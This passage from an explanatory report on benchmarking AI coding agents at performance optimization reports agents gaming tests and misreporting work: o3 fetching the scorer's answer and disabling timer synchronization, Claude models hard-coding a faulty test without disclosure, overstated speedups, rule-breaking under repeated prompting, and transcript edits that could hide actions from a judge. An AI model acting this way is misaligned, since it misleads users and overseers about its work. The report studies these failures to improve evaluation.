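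| Shortcut concealed | The same code and time | "100× faster because of better memory access" | False, and the agent had evidence against it |
| "No further speedup is possible" | The agent's version takes 5.0 s, and it finds nothing faster | "This is the limit of the hardware" | False if an expert's version takes 2.0 s, but probably a mistake |

An agent's false claim that a program cannot be made faster is the hardest case to catch, because nothing in the transcript contradicts it and an evaluator needs a faster program to refute it. Claude Opus 4.5 made this kind of claim when it stopped early on the hiring test, and Hume could recognize the error only because he knew that better scores were possible. A transcript can still show whether the agent calculated the limit, measured it or guessed. In all three cases, the agent could honestly have said "I found nothing faster."

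### Asking models about their shortcuts

In 2025, METR asked OpenAI's o3 about its own cheating on tasks that included writing a fast kernel. The kernel code o3 wrote searched the running program for the answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the synchronization that the timer relied on. A comment in the code described both tricks.

After o3 produced one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This shows that o3 could recognize the problem when asked, though it may not have considered the question while writing the code. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

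Ghosh's November 2026 study tested newer models and asked for a full report instead of a yes or no. Its main experiment used programming tasks in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer. A correct program would fail that test, so a model could pass it only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cheated 55 times in total, always by writing code that treated the faulty test as a special case.

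Each session ended as soon as the program passed. Ghosh then asked the same model to write a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. In one, the model wrote that its program passed "only because I hard-coded one test input."

Before that request, the models had disclosed almost nothing:

| Model | Times it cheated | Disclosed without being asked | Disclosed in the final report |
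|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked, so they omitted information rather than stating anything false. The omission would still mislead a user who saw only that the tests passed. Simply asking for a report removed the problem in this experiment.

The result may not hold for optimization tasks. The shortcuts were easy to describe, the models came from one developer, and they had nothing to lose by admitting a shortcut because the task was already over. An agent that has spent eight hours on a kernel may have dozens of results to summarize, and it may not know that its best one is false.

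### Overstated results in coding work

Anthropic has tested whether its models honestly summarize a coding session in which tests failed and some features were missing. According to Digital Applied (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a wider range of behavior. In about 3,200 automated investigations per model, an AI judge scored false claims of completion, important omissions and failure to disclose bad or lazy work. Opus 5 misled users about as often as Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, or less often. It improved most on omissions, undisclosed bad work and deliberate deception, but it sometimes confessed to problems in a distracting, overdramatic way.

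Another test is closer to performance engineering, where a flawed measurement can make code look much faster than it is. Anthropic gave the models small data analysis programs with planted flaws, such as code that replaced broken measurements with zero. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 noticed the problem and told the user in every case. The flaws were obvious, so the result is weaker evidence that the models would report a subtle timing error.

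Opus 5 did worse at admitting uncertainty. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A model that does this could easily present a suspected hardware limit as a proven one.

Reports from everyday work contain many more problems than the best results on Anthropic's summary test would suggest. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) and three or more in 57. The 37% is not comparable with Fable 5's 4.6%, because Anthropic tested whether a model would hide obvious failures, while Yang and colleagues counted even a long report as unfaithful if a single claim went beyond the evidence.

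Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still requested 100 results, so the change had no effect there. An optimization can fail in the same way if the agent speeds up a function that the slow workload never calls.

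Another 7% of the claims presented a possible cause as an established one. An agent doing performance engineering can make this mistake by naming a bottleneck it hasn't isolated, and it may then give up too early or optimize the wrong code.

Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent work. The medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few difficult cases raised the averages.

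*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same tendency to overstate success when coding agents built or improved other AI agents. Nine final reports contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted it. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a file without having run that version. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four tasks on which its final version had become worse, although its own tests had recorded all four. A speedup report with the same omission would give the average gain and leave out the inputs on which the code got slower.

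### Performance fixes in real projects

*Merged, Not Measured*, published in September 2026, checked agents' performance claims in open-source software. Its researchers started with 71,677 changes that six coding agents had proposed by October 2025. A text filter, language models and a manual review narrowed these down to 1,262 performance fixes in 582 projects. The projects had merged 57% of the fixes on which they had reached a decision.

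Agents rarely backed their claims with measurements, reporting them for 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones. Only 11% of all fixes included a performance test or benchmark, and some of those tests were useless. One required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the original version already took about 0.04 milliseconds.

Peng and colleagues report a much higher figure, with some form of validation for 82% of agents' performance changes and 81% of humans'. They counted reasoning about the code as validation, even without a measurement. Reasoning can show that a program does less work, but only a measurement can show how much time that saves. Their sample is also newer, and validation rose over time in both groups, from about 70% to more than 90% by June 2026. Peng and colleagues did not re-run any of the claimed speedups.

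*Merged, Not Measured* tested 23 rejected fixes for which the agent had reported a measurement. It counted a claim as reproduced if at least half of the claimed improvement appeared, so a claimed 3× speedup needed a measured speedup of at least 2×. It also tested 30 merged fixes, running each version 12 times at each of three input sizes. The rule for these was stricter, since a fix had to make the program at least 5% faster on the largest input and reach any figure the agent had given.

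| Result | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Met the researchers' standard | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but by too little | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 23 | 30 |

The two columns are not comparable, because the researchers chose and tested the fixes differently. The figures also don't show how often agents' fixes fail in general. For 16 of the rejected fixes, the AI agent that ran the tests had to invent a workload, which may not have matched the one behind the original claim. The merged fixes had to be easy to build and time, which favored small changes with small gains.

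Still, the results include one of the few direct comparisons between claimed and re-measured speedups. Agents had claimed a specific speedup for ten of the merged fixes. Four of these reached the claimed figure, three gave a smaller speedup, and three gave no speedup or a slowdown. Of the 16 rejected fixes with a specific claim, only two reached the claimed figure.

Some of the failures look like careless measurement. An agent working on a fix to an add-on for the 3D program Blender profiled the same version of the code as both "before" and "after." The new version was 57 times slower on one benchmark. In another case, an agent claimed a speedup of 2 to 7 times for a function that was slower at every input size tested.

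Other descriptions didn't match the code. One agent said it had split a website's code into smaller pieces, but its change contained no such split and the finished files were identical to the originals. The agent could have checked this claim against its own code. We can't tell from the published change whether it knew the claim was false.

An agent can also report a speedup accurately but leave out a change in the code's behavior. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently on inputs that the agent's tests didn't cover, and the description didn't mention the difference. For example, one faster rate limiter, a program that restricts how often each client can make requests, let a blocked client through when more than 1,024 clients were active.

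Reviewers asked for a measurement on only 3% of the rejected fixes and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. Asking could help. When a reviewer asked Copilot how much one caching change would actually save, Copilot conceded that the gains were "much smaller than initially described," and the project rejected the fix.

When people merged their own agent's fixes, they did so within an hour in 209 of 306 cases, nearly all without a written comment. One person took four minutes to merge a Codex change that was supposed to store a sound recording's frequency data for reuse. The code never filled in a field it needed to recognize the stored data, so it still recalculated the frequencies each time.

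Projects that had merged at most 40% of agents' earlier changes accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. A merged fix is therefore weak evidence that the agent's performance claim was true.

### How a benchmark could score the report

GSO's exploit detector illustrates how little benchmarks use agents' reports. Shetty and Jain give the detector the agent's patch but not the agent's explanation. This is sensible for deciding whether a speedup is valid, since a persuasive explanation could mislead the detector, but it also means that an agent that discloses a shortcut gets the same result as one that hides it.

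A benchmark could keep that score for the code and add a separate one for the report. Every agent would have to submit a report with the five parts of the definition above. The evaluator would then time the final program on new inputs, as the judge in Budanaz and colleagues' benchmark already does, and calculate

$$\text{overstatement} = \frac{\text{claimed speedup}}{\text{re-measured speedup}}$$

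A benchmark can measure overstatement by dividing the speedup an agent claims by the speedup the evaluator measures. An agent that claims a speedup of 3 when the evaluator measures 2 scores 1.5, and an accurate report scores about 1. The benchmark would need to allow for timing noise and for the conditions the agent stated. If the agent claims a speedup only for large inputs, the evaluator should re-measure it on large inputs.

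Checking an agent's report for omissions requires a record of its work. Ghosh warns that an agent may be able to edit a transcript stored on its own machine. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting such a transcript hid two actions from a simple automated judge, but a signed log outside the agent's reach preserved them. Sonnet 5.5 did not edit its transcript in any of 40 test runs, so the signed log is a precaution against a possible problem rather than a common one.

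A language model can do much of the work of comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of common reporting errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. With only a short request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The detector with the list still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so an evaluator would need to check a sample by hand.

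An agent's claim that a program can't be made much faster needs a different test, because the record of its work may not contradict the claim even if it's false. The evaluator could ask each agent how likely it is that someone could make the program another 10% faster, then give the code to experts or fresh agents. If an agent answers "5%" on 100 tasks and others find such an improvement on 60, its reports are badly overconfident. If the others find no improvement, one may still exist, so this method can't confirm that a program has reached its limit.

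The speedup score and the report score should stay separate. If they were combined, a large speedup could make up for a false report, or an agent could earn a good total by doing little and describing it accurately. The report score also has to reward useful detail, since an agent could avoid every false statement by claiming almost nothing.

Telling agents about the check may change how they work. When Ghosh added a notice that a person would review the work, Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 6 of 60 tasks instead of 22. That is good for users, but evaluators who want to know how agents behave unsupervised would also have to test them without the notice.

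Using the scores in training is riskier. METR warns that if developers punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Punishing disclosed shortcuts could likewise teach a model to stop disclosing them. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring program instead, which removes the benefit of the shortcut without penalizing the agent for revealing it.

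## How is the human expert standard set?

Whether an agent has beaten human experts depends on which human result the evaluator compares it with. On a kernel task, Claude Opus 4.7 passed the mark that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, worked on a program that people had been speeding up for almost two years. METR found that a human could have matched the model's gains for about $3,300, or 22 hours at the wage METR assumed. These results are consistent because the kernel task starts from very slow code, whereas people had already made the easy gains in the other program.

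Evaluators set the mark in five main ways:

| Standard | Example | The agent reaches it when |
|---|---|---|
| Merged patch | GSO, SWE-fficiency | Its code is as fast as the change a project accepted |
| Time limit | RE-Bench, Anthropic's kernel task | It scores as well as a person would in a set number of hours |
| Public record | NanoGPT speedrun | It beats the best result anyone has submitted |
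| Hardware bound | SOL-ExecBench | Its code runs as fast as the chip allows |
| Cost | Expenditure horizon | It gains as much as a person would for the same money |

### An expert's merged patch

Using a merged patch as the standard takes the evaluator almost no work, because a developer has already written it and other people have reviewed it. It is also realistic, since the project used the code. But developers usually stop when the program is fast enough and other work is waiting. An agent that beats the patch has made the program faster than the developer did, but the developer might have made it much faster with another week.

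The size of a speedup is a poor measure of skill because it also depends on how slow the original program was. The expert speedup of 249,000 times in SWE-fficiency is probably due more to a very slow program than to extraordinary engineering.

A patch doesn't show how long the work behind it took. METR asked contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun how many hours they had spent on particular records. One had spent about 40 hours reading and experimenting before submitting a fairly small patch. An AI judge, given the patch and the discussion around it, estimated about 7 hours. Among the other records, a one-line change that gained 1.3% took 5 hours, and a change that gained 0.3% took 16 hours.

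Merged patches become outdated as an expert standard. They are public, so later models may have seen them in training. Newer processors and compilers can also reduce the speedup a patch gives, and many of SWE-Perf's reference speedups have failed to reproduce on other machines.

### A fixed number of hours

A time limit makes the human effort explicit. METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven AI research tasks, each rated at eight hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with other tasks to measure the length of tasks AI agents can complete. An agent succeeded on a RE-Bench task if it reached the average score of human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

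For its hiring test, Anthropic quotes the best two-hour result among its candidates, which is a much higher standard than the average. That candidate had help from Claude 4, so the score partly reflects the AI's work.

The choice of people matters at least as much. Kwa and colleagues used skilled professionals in software, machine learning and security who had about five years of relevant experience on average but hadn't worked on the code before. On a set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. If the same ratio applied to an eight-hour task, someone who knew the code well could finish it in half an hour to an hour and a half. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did.

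The result also depends on the time limit. On RE-Bench, agents did better than people with small time budgets and worse with large ones, so a two-hour limit and a long one could lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent. A time limit also doesn't account for computing costs, although an agent may run dozens of experiments in the time a person runs one.

#### Anthropic's kernel thresholds

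Anthropic's system cards convert speedups on one kernel task into hours of human work. In November 2025, Anthropic estimated that a 4-fold speedup took an expert about one hour and a 200-fold speedup about eight hours. The July 2026 card also has a 40-hour mark. The table compares the models' best results with these marks.

| Mark or model | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 1 hour of human work | 4× |
| 8 hours of human work | 200× |
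| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252× |
| 40 hours of human work | 300× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 431× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 449× |

By these estimates, a human expert makes the kernel 50 times faster between hours 1 and 8, but only another 1.5 times faster between hours 8 and 40. Claude Opus 5's kernel is 1.5 times faster than the 40-hour estimate. The card gives no estimate beyond 40 hours, so this result doesn't show that the model did several more weeks of human work. A person might never reach that speed, or might reach it in an afternoon after finding the right trick.

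A standard set in hours also assumes that the agent follows the same rules as the person. Anthropic used to report results on two other versions of this task, which restricted the optimizations allowed. Its harness repeatedly asked the model whether it could do more, which often led recent Claude models to break the restrictions, and the grading program didn't reject the results. Anthropic dropped both versions because the scores had come to measure both skill and willingness to break instructions.

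Models can quickly surpass an expert standard, as another task in the same suite shows. The agent has to speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. An expert's solution made the program 4 times faster, which Anthropic equates with four to eight hours of work. Claude Opus 4.5 made it 16.5 times faster, and Claude Opus 5 made it 68.5 times faster. Anthropic then added a harder version that starts from already optimized code, which Opus 5 still made 14 times faster. For both versions, the card equates a speedup of 4 times with four to eight hours of work. That estimate looks too low for the harder version, since a person would presumably need longer to make optimized code four times faster.

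By July 2026, Opus 5 had exceeded the top human mark on all but two tasks in the suite. One exception was writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 81% of the complex tests, below the 40-hour mark of 90%. Anthropic still publishes the results to compare models but no longer relies on them to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### A public record

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. A record like this is much harder to beat than a patch that one developer wrote between other tasks.

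The list of records omits the attempts that failed. The contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days of a Christmas break, and only one became a record.

It also omits work done elsewhere. When METR classified the records by where their ideas came from, it found that techniques imported from papers and software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted ideas contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. In one early record, a contributor cut the time by about 30% by adopting a new PyTorch feature for attention, but PyTorch's developers had already done the hard part. An agent that beats the record has outperformed the combined work of a whole community and the research it borrowed from, which is impressive but hard to compare with the work of one engineer.

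Even the record times are less reliable than they look. Contestants' machines differ slightly, so each new entry is timed against a rerun of the previous one, and the time saved is subtracted from the official record. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but that version took 86.74 when the next contestant reran it. The new version took 86.22 seconds on the same machine, a saving of 0.52, so the official record became 85.58.

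Records keep changing, and some are no longer set by humans alone. Four of the records set between late 2025 and early 2026 are credited to both a person and an AI agent. One of these agents, Station, found that compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

An evaluator could start from a record set before agents took part, but the model may have been trained on the improvements that followed. METR tried this with a record from November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named one that a contestant had introduced two records later. METR did not use those runs as evidence.

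### A bound from the hardware

SOL-ExecBench measures agents against the chip's limits. Lin and colleagues compute the bound for each task with a tool called SOLAR, which works in three steps:

1. It runs the PyTorch reference program and records every operation and the size of the data passing between operations.
2. It rewrites the operations in one mathematical notation, from which it can count the arithmetic and the bytes. If an operation is new to the tool, a language model writes the conversion and checks it against PyTorch's own output.
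3. It divides both counts by the chip's speeds and takes the longer time.

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{arithmetic speed}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The byte count assumes ideal fusion, in which intermediate results never go to the GPU's main memory and back. SOLAR can also account for limited on-chip memory, which gives a more realistic bound for programs that reuse a lot of data.

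One task comes from the language model Jamba-Reasoning-3B. Its kernel multiplies two matrices and adds a third to the result. Moving the required data, about 126 MB, takes about 0.016 milliseconds at the B200's bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes per second. The kernel also performs 427 operations for every byte moved, which takes 0.06 milliseconds. The bound is 0.06 milliseconds because the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data.

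The SOL score then places the agent's running time $T_k$ relative to this bound and a baseline time $T_b$:

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

Suppose the baseline kernel for the Jamba task takes 0.18 milliseconds and the agent's takes 0.10. The baseline is 0.12 milliseconds above the bound and the agent's kernel is 0.04 above it, so the score is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 0.75.

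Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel could be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still take more than 10 times as long as the bound. Some kernels with a threefold speedup had closed less than 20% of the gap between PyTorch and the bound, while others had closed more than 80%.

The bound doesn't measure what a human expert could achieve. Real chips slow down when they get hot or reach their power limit, and even professional code can fall far short of the theoretical peak, as Intel's mathematics library did in Leiserson's lecture. A reader can't tell from a score of 0.75 whether a good engineer would have reached 0.6 or 0.95. The baseline doesn't help, because it also comes from AI agents. Lin and colleagues had several agents work on each task in rounds, building on one another's solutions, and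 kept the fastest valid kernel.

The bound stays valid for as long as people use that chip at that clock speed. The score can change sooner, because the team may replace the baseline when better kernels appear. If the baseline in the example fell from 0.18 to 0.10 milliseconds, the score for the agent's same kernel would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. Scores from different releases of the benchmark may therefore not be comparable.

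### The cost of the same gain

None of these marks tells a company whether to spend its next $1,000 on an agent or on an engineer. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that does, the expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which a human and an agent would achieve the same improvement. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the improvements that an agent and a human make for $x$ dollars, the horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well:

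$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

METR estimated that people need about $2,500 for each 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun. Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000, another 0.2% for the next $2,000, and then nothing more.

| Total spending | Agent's gain | Human's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
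| $5,000 | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The curves meet at $3,000, which is the agent's horizon. A sensible company would switch to a human after spending $1,000 on the agent, because beyond that point the agent costs $10,000 per 1%, four times as much as a person. That first $1,000 buys what would have cost $2,500 in human work. METR calls the $1,500 difference the cost saving. It is closer to the agent's economic value than the horizon is, but harder to estimate from noisy data.

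#### The apple-picking model

Running an agent ten times won't necessarily beat a person with a $10,000 budget, even if the agent beats a person at $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach every branch.

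Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples within the robot's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ the money spent on the human and the agent, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which they find apples. Then

$$\text{apples remaining} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term represents the easier improvements, which both the agent and the human can make, and the second represents those that only the human can make. However much a company spends on the agent alone, it will miss the share $1-\lambda$ of the improvements.

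Suppose the agent can reach only half the apples but finds them ten times as fast per dollar as the human does ($r_A = 1$ and $r_H = 0.1$ per $1,000). For the first $3,000 spent on each, the agent picks 48% of all the apples and the human picks 26%. For the next $3,000, the agent picks only another 2%, while the human picks another 19%. The human catches up at about $6,900, which is the agent's horizon in this example.

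The model also says when to switch. Spending on the agent is worthwhile until its next dollar finds no more apples than a human's would, which happens at

$$x_A = \frac{\ln\left[\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H} - 1\right)\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right]}{r_A}$$

With these numbers, the switch comes at about $2,200, long before the horizon. By then the agent has picked what would have cost a human about $5,900 to pick.

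Two consequences matter when setting a human standard. First, people's earlier work on a program doesn't by itself shorten an agent's horizon, because people find easy and hard improvements alike, but earlier work by another agent does shorten it. Second, a better model speeds up progress only temporarily. It quickly makes the improvements that were just beyond the previous model's ability, and people have to make the rest until the next model arrives.

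The model is deliberately simple. Cunningham and Shetty assume that people find hard improvements at the same rate as easy ones and that neither side can direct its search. They also leave out the computing power that experiments need, which may limit AI research more than ideas do. Their estimate of what agents could do in March 2026 is very loose, ranging from about a week of professional work in one passage to about a month in another.

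### Six runs on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the measure by giving six AI models the NanoGPT code from record 78, set in March 2026. That code completed training in 85.56 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including model usage and GPU time. The agents had 32 GPUs and could time their programs without limit. Because agents often declared they had finished before trying very hard, the harness kept prompting them to continue.

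All the runs appeared to make progress, but some of it was noise, so METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed no gains in the reruns, which left both with a horizon of about zero. The other four models had made real improvements, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, cutting the training time by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5, which cut it by about 1%. Each of these cuts is roughly equal to the gain from one or two human records.

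METR asked the person who maintains the speedrun to review ten changes by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and seven were good enough to merge. The maintainer's favorite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training data, a gain of about 0.4%. The model had found the bottleneck by studying step times in its own logs. Opus 4.8's best idea was to spend a larger share of the training on long texts, which let the run finish about 60 steps sooner.

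The maintainer rejected changes that were tailored too closely to reaching the accuracy target. Opus 4.8 had its program stop training at the first check that met the target, and GPT-5.5 froze large parts of the model once its accuracy was very near the target. METR considers this a special case of test exploitation, although the maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable. The accepted changes were mostly small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings.

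The rejected changes were among the larger ones, so mergeable changes accounted for less than 70% of the speedup, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. That leaves useful gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people could have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250 at METR's rate. The published horizons count all the gains that survived re-testing, including those from changes the maintainer would reject.

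### How firm is the human price?

The figure of $2,500 comes from interviews with two contributors and estimates by an AI model. The contributors had set about 30% of all the records, and METR asked them about six in detail. These six took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% but were too low for the six records, so METR multiplied its figures by 1.58 to match the contributors'. That gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

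The scaling factor alone could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the price between about $1,600 and $3,900. METR tested a wider range:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

People overtake the agents almost immediately if human work is cheap, but the agents' programs look very valuable if it is expensive. The $14,400 horizon is larger than the budget of any run, so using it also means assuming that Opus 4.8 would have gained nothing from further spending.

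METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human effort. Its estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent in a year thinking about the contest and discussing it with others. Spread over that person's 18 records, that time would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours the contributors reported for the six records. The estimate also excludes the research papers behind some of the ideas and a few thousand dollars of GPU use per contributor. The agents' costs do include GPU time, which made up 70% to 90% of the total for most runs. These omissions all make the human work look cheaper and so shorten the agents' horizons.

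The agents' side of the comparison has weaknesses too. METR considers its harness inefficient because agents with constant access to 32 GPUs ran many wasteful experiments. It doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, since most of the agents' curves had flattened by the time people caught up. Record 78 also contained some work by agents, which, under the apple-picking model, leaves fewer improvements for the next agent to find. Training a model on the speedrun would distort the comparison further, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it does this.

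The measure also covers only agents working alone, although a person with an agent might do better than either. It suits programs that improve in many small steps. If progress comes from a rare breakthrough after months of effort, a few runs are not enough to estimate either curve well.

The July figures for the models are already out of date, since METR (2026) reports a strong result by Claude Mythos 5.2 on a cheaper version of the speedrun. The expenditure horizon requires a budget at which people catch up with the agent, so it may eventually stop working as a measure if an agent stays ahead at every budget. METR suggests that evaluators could then report what a 1% gain costs with the agent, as they now do for people.

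## How do agents compare with human experts in late 2026?

In late 2026, AI agents usually match or beat skilled people on optimization tasks that a computer can score quickly. They still trail experts when feedback is slow or unclear, as it often is when a researcher decides what to work on. People also contribute a lot to the most impressive agent results by building the search system, setting up the problem and rejecting bad changes.

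### METR's November update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest measurements of skills that matter for AI research. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually did at least as well as the skilled people METR had tested.

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

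An agent that succeeds only half the time on an optimization task can still be useful, even though a worker with that record would be hard to employ. A company can run the agent several times and keep the fastest correct program.

The human data in this comparison are less certain than the AI data. METR estimates a task's length from the average time of the people who completed it, and uses a rougher estimate if nobody did. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, points out that averaging this way ignores failed attempts and treats an average of a few people as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

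The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their faster times would make those tasks look too short, so the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low and the true trend would be steeper than estimated.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also includes open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, based on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Kinniment and colleagues, models are also improving on such hard-to-score tasks,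 but from a lower level.

The likely reason is that training by reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. A computer can score code or mathematics automatically, but it can't easily score a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Performance tasks give the kind of quick, numerical feedback that models have learned from most, so they probably show agents at their best.

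Optimization benchmarks can also miss poor judgment, because the evaluator usually chooses what to measure before the agent starts. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, though it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A performance engineer makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether users care more about waiting time or memory use.

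Anthropic saw something similar in biology with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The model's system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

### The Budget NanoGPT Speedrun

Since September 2026, METR has run pre-release tests of three Claude models on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the public contest. The test lets METR compare successive models on a problem where people have already found the easy gains.

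| Model | METR's summary published | Access | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | 10 business days, with the model's reasoning visible | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, further tasks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 10 business days | Four further tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Access to one snapshot of the model | A questionnaire and an interview |

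For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and supplemented it with its own tests. METR relied much more on the speedrun for Mythos 5.2. It concluded that this model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", primarily because of the model's strong speedrun performance. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

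METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 to judge whether using it would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's safety policies or whether it was well aligned.

These conclusions are not fully independent, because Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of the three evaluations. METR wrote the first draft of each summary, approved the final version, and received no payment for any of the evaluations.

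Mythos 5.2's improvement over Fable 5.1 doesn't establish how it would do against a human contestant with the same budget, which is what METR's expenditure horizon measures. Training on the speedrun, if Anthropic does any, could also explain part of the improvement.

According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Customers who want faster training code can therefore probably get about the same ability from Fable 5.2 that METR saw in Mythos 5.2.

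### Agents against the speedrun's human record

Prime Intellect has compared agents with people more directly on another version of the speedrun, called the optimizer track. Contestants try to reach a target accuracy in as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the model's weights), the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. Counting steps avoids timing noise, although training still varies randomly from run to run. But the count doesn't include how long each step takes, so a program that needs fewer steps may not run faster.

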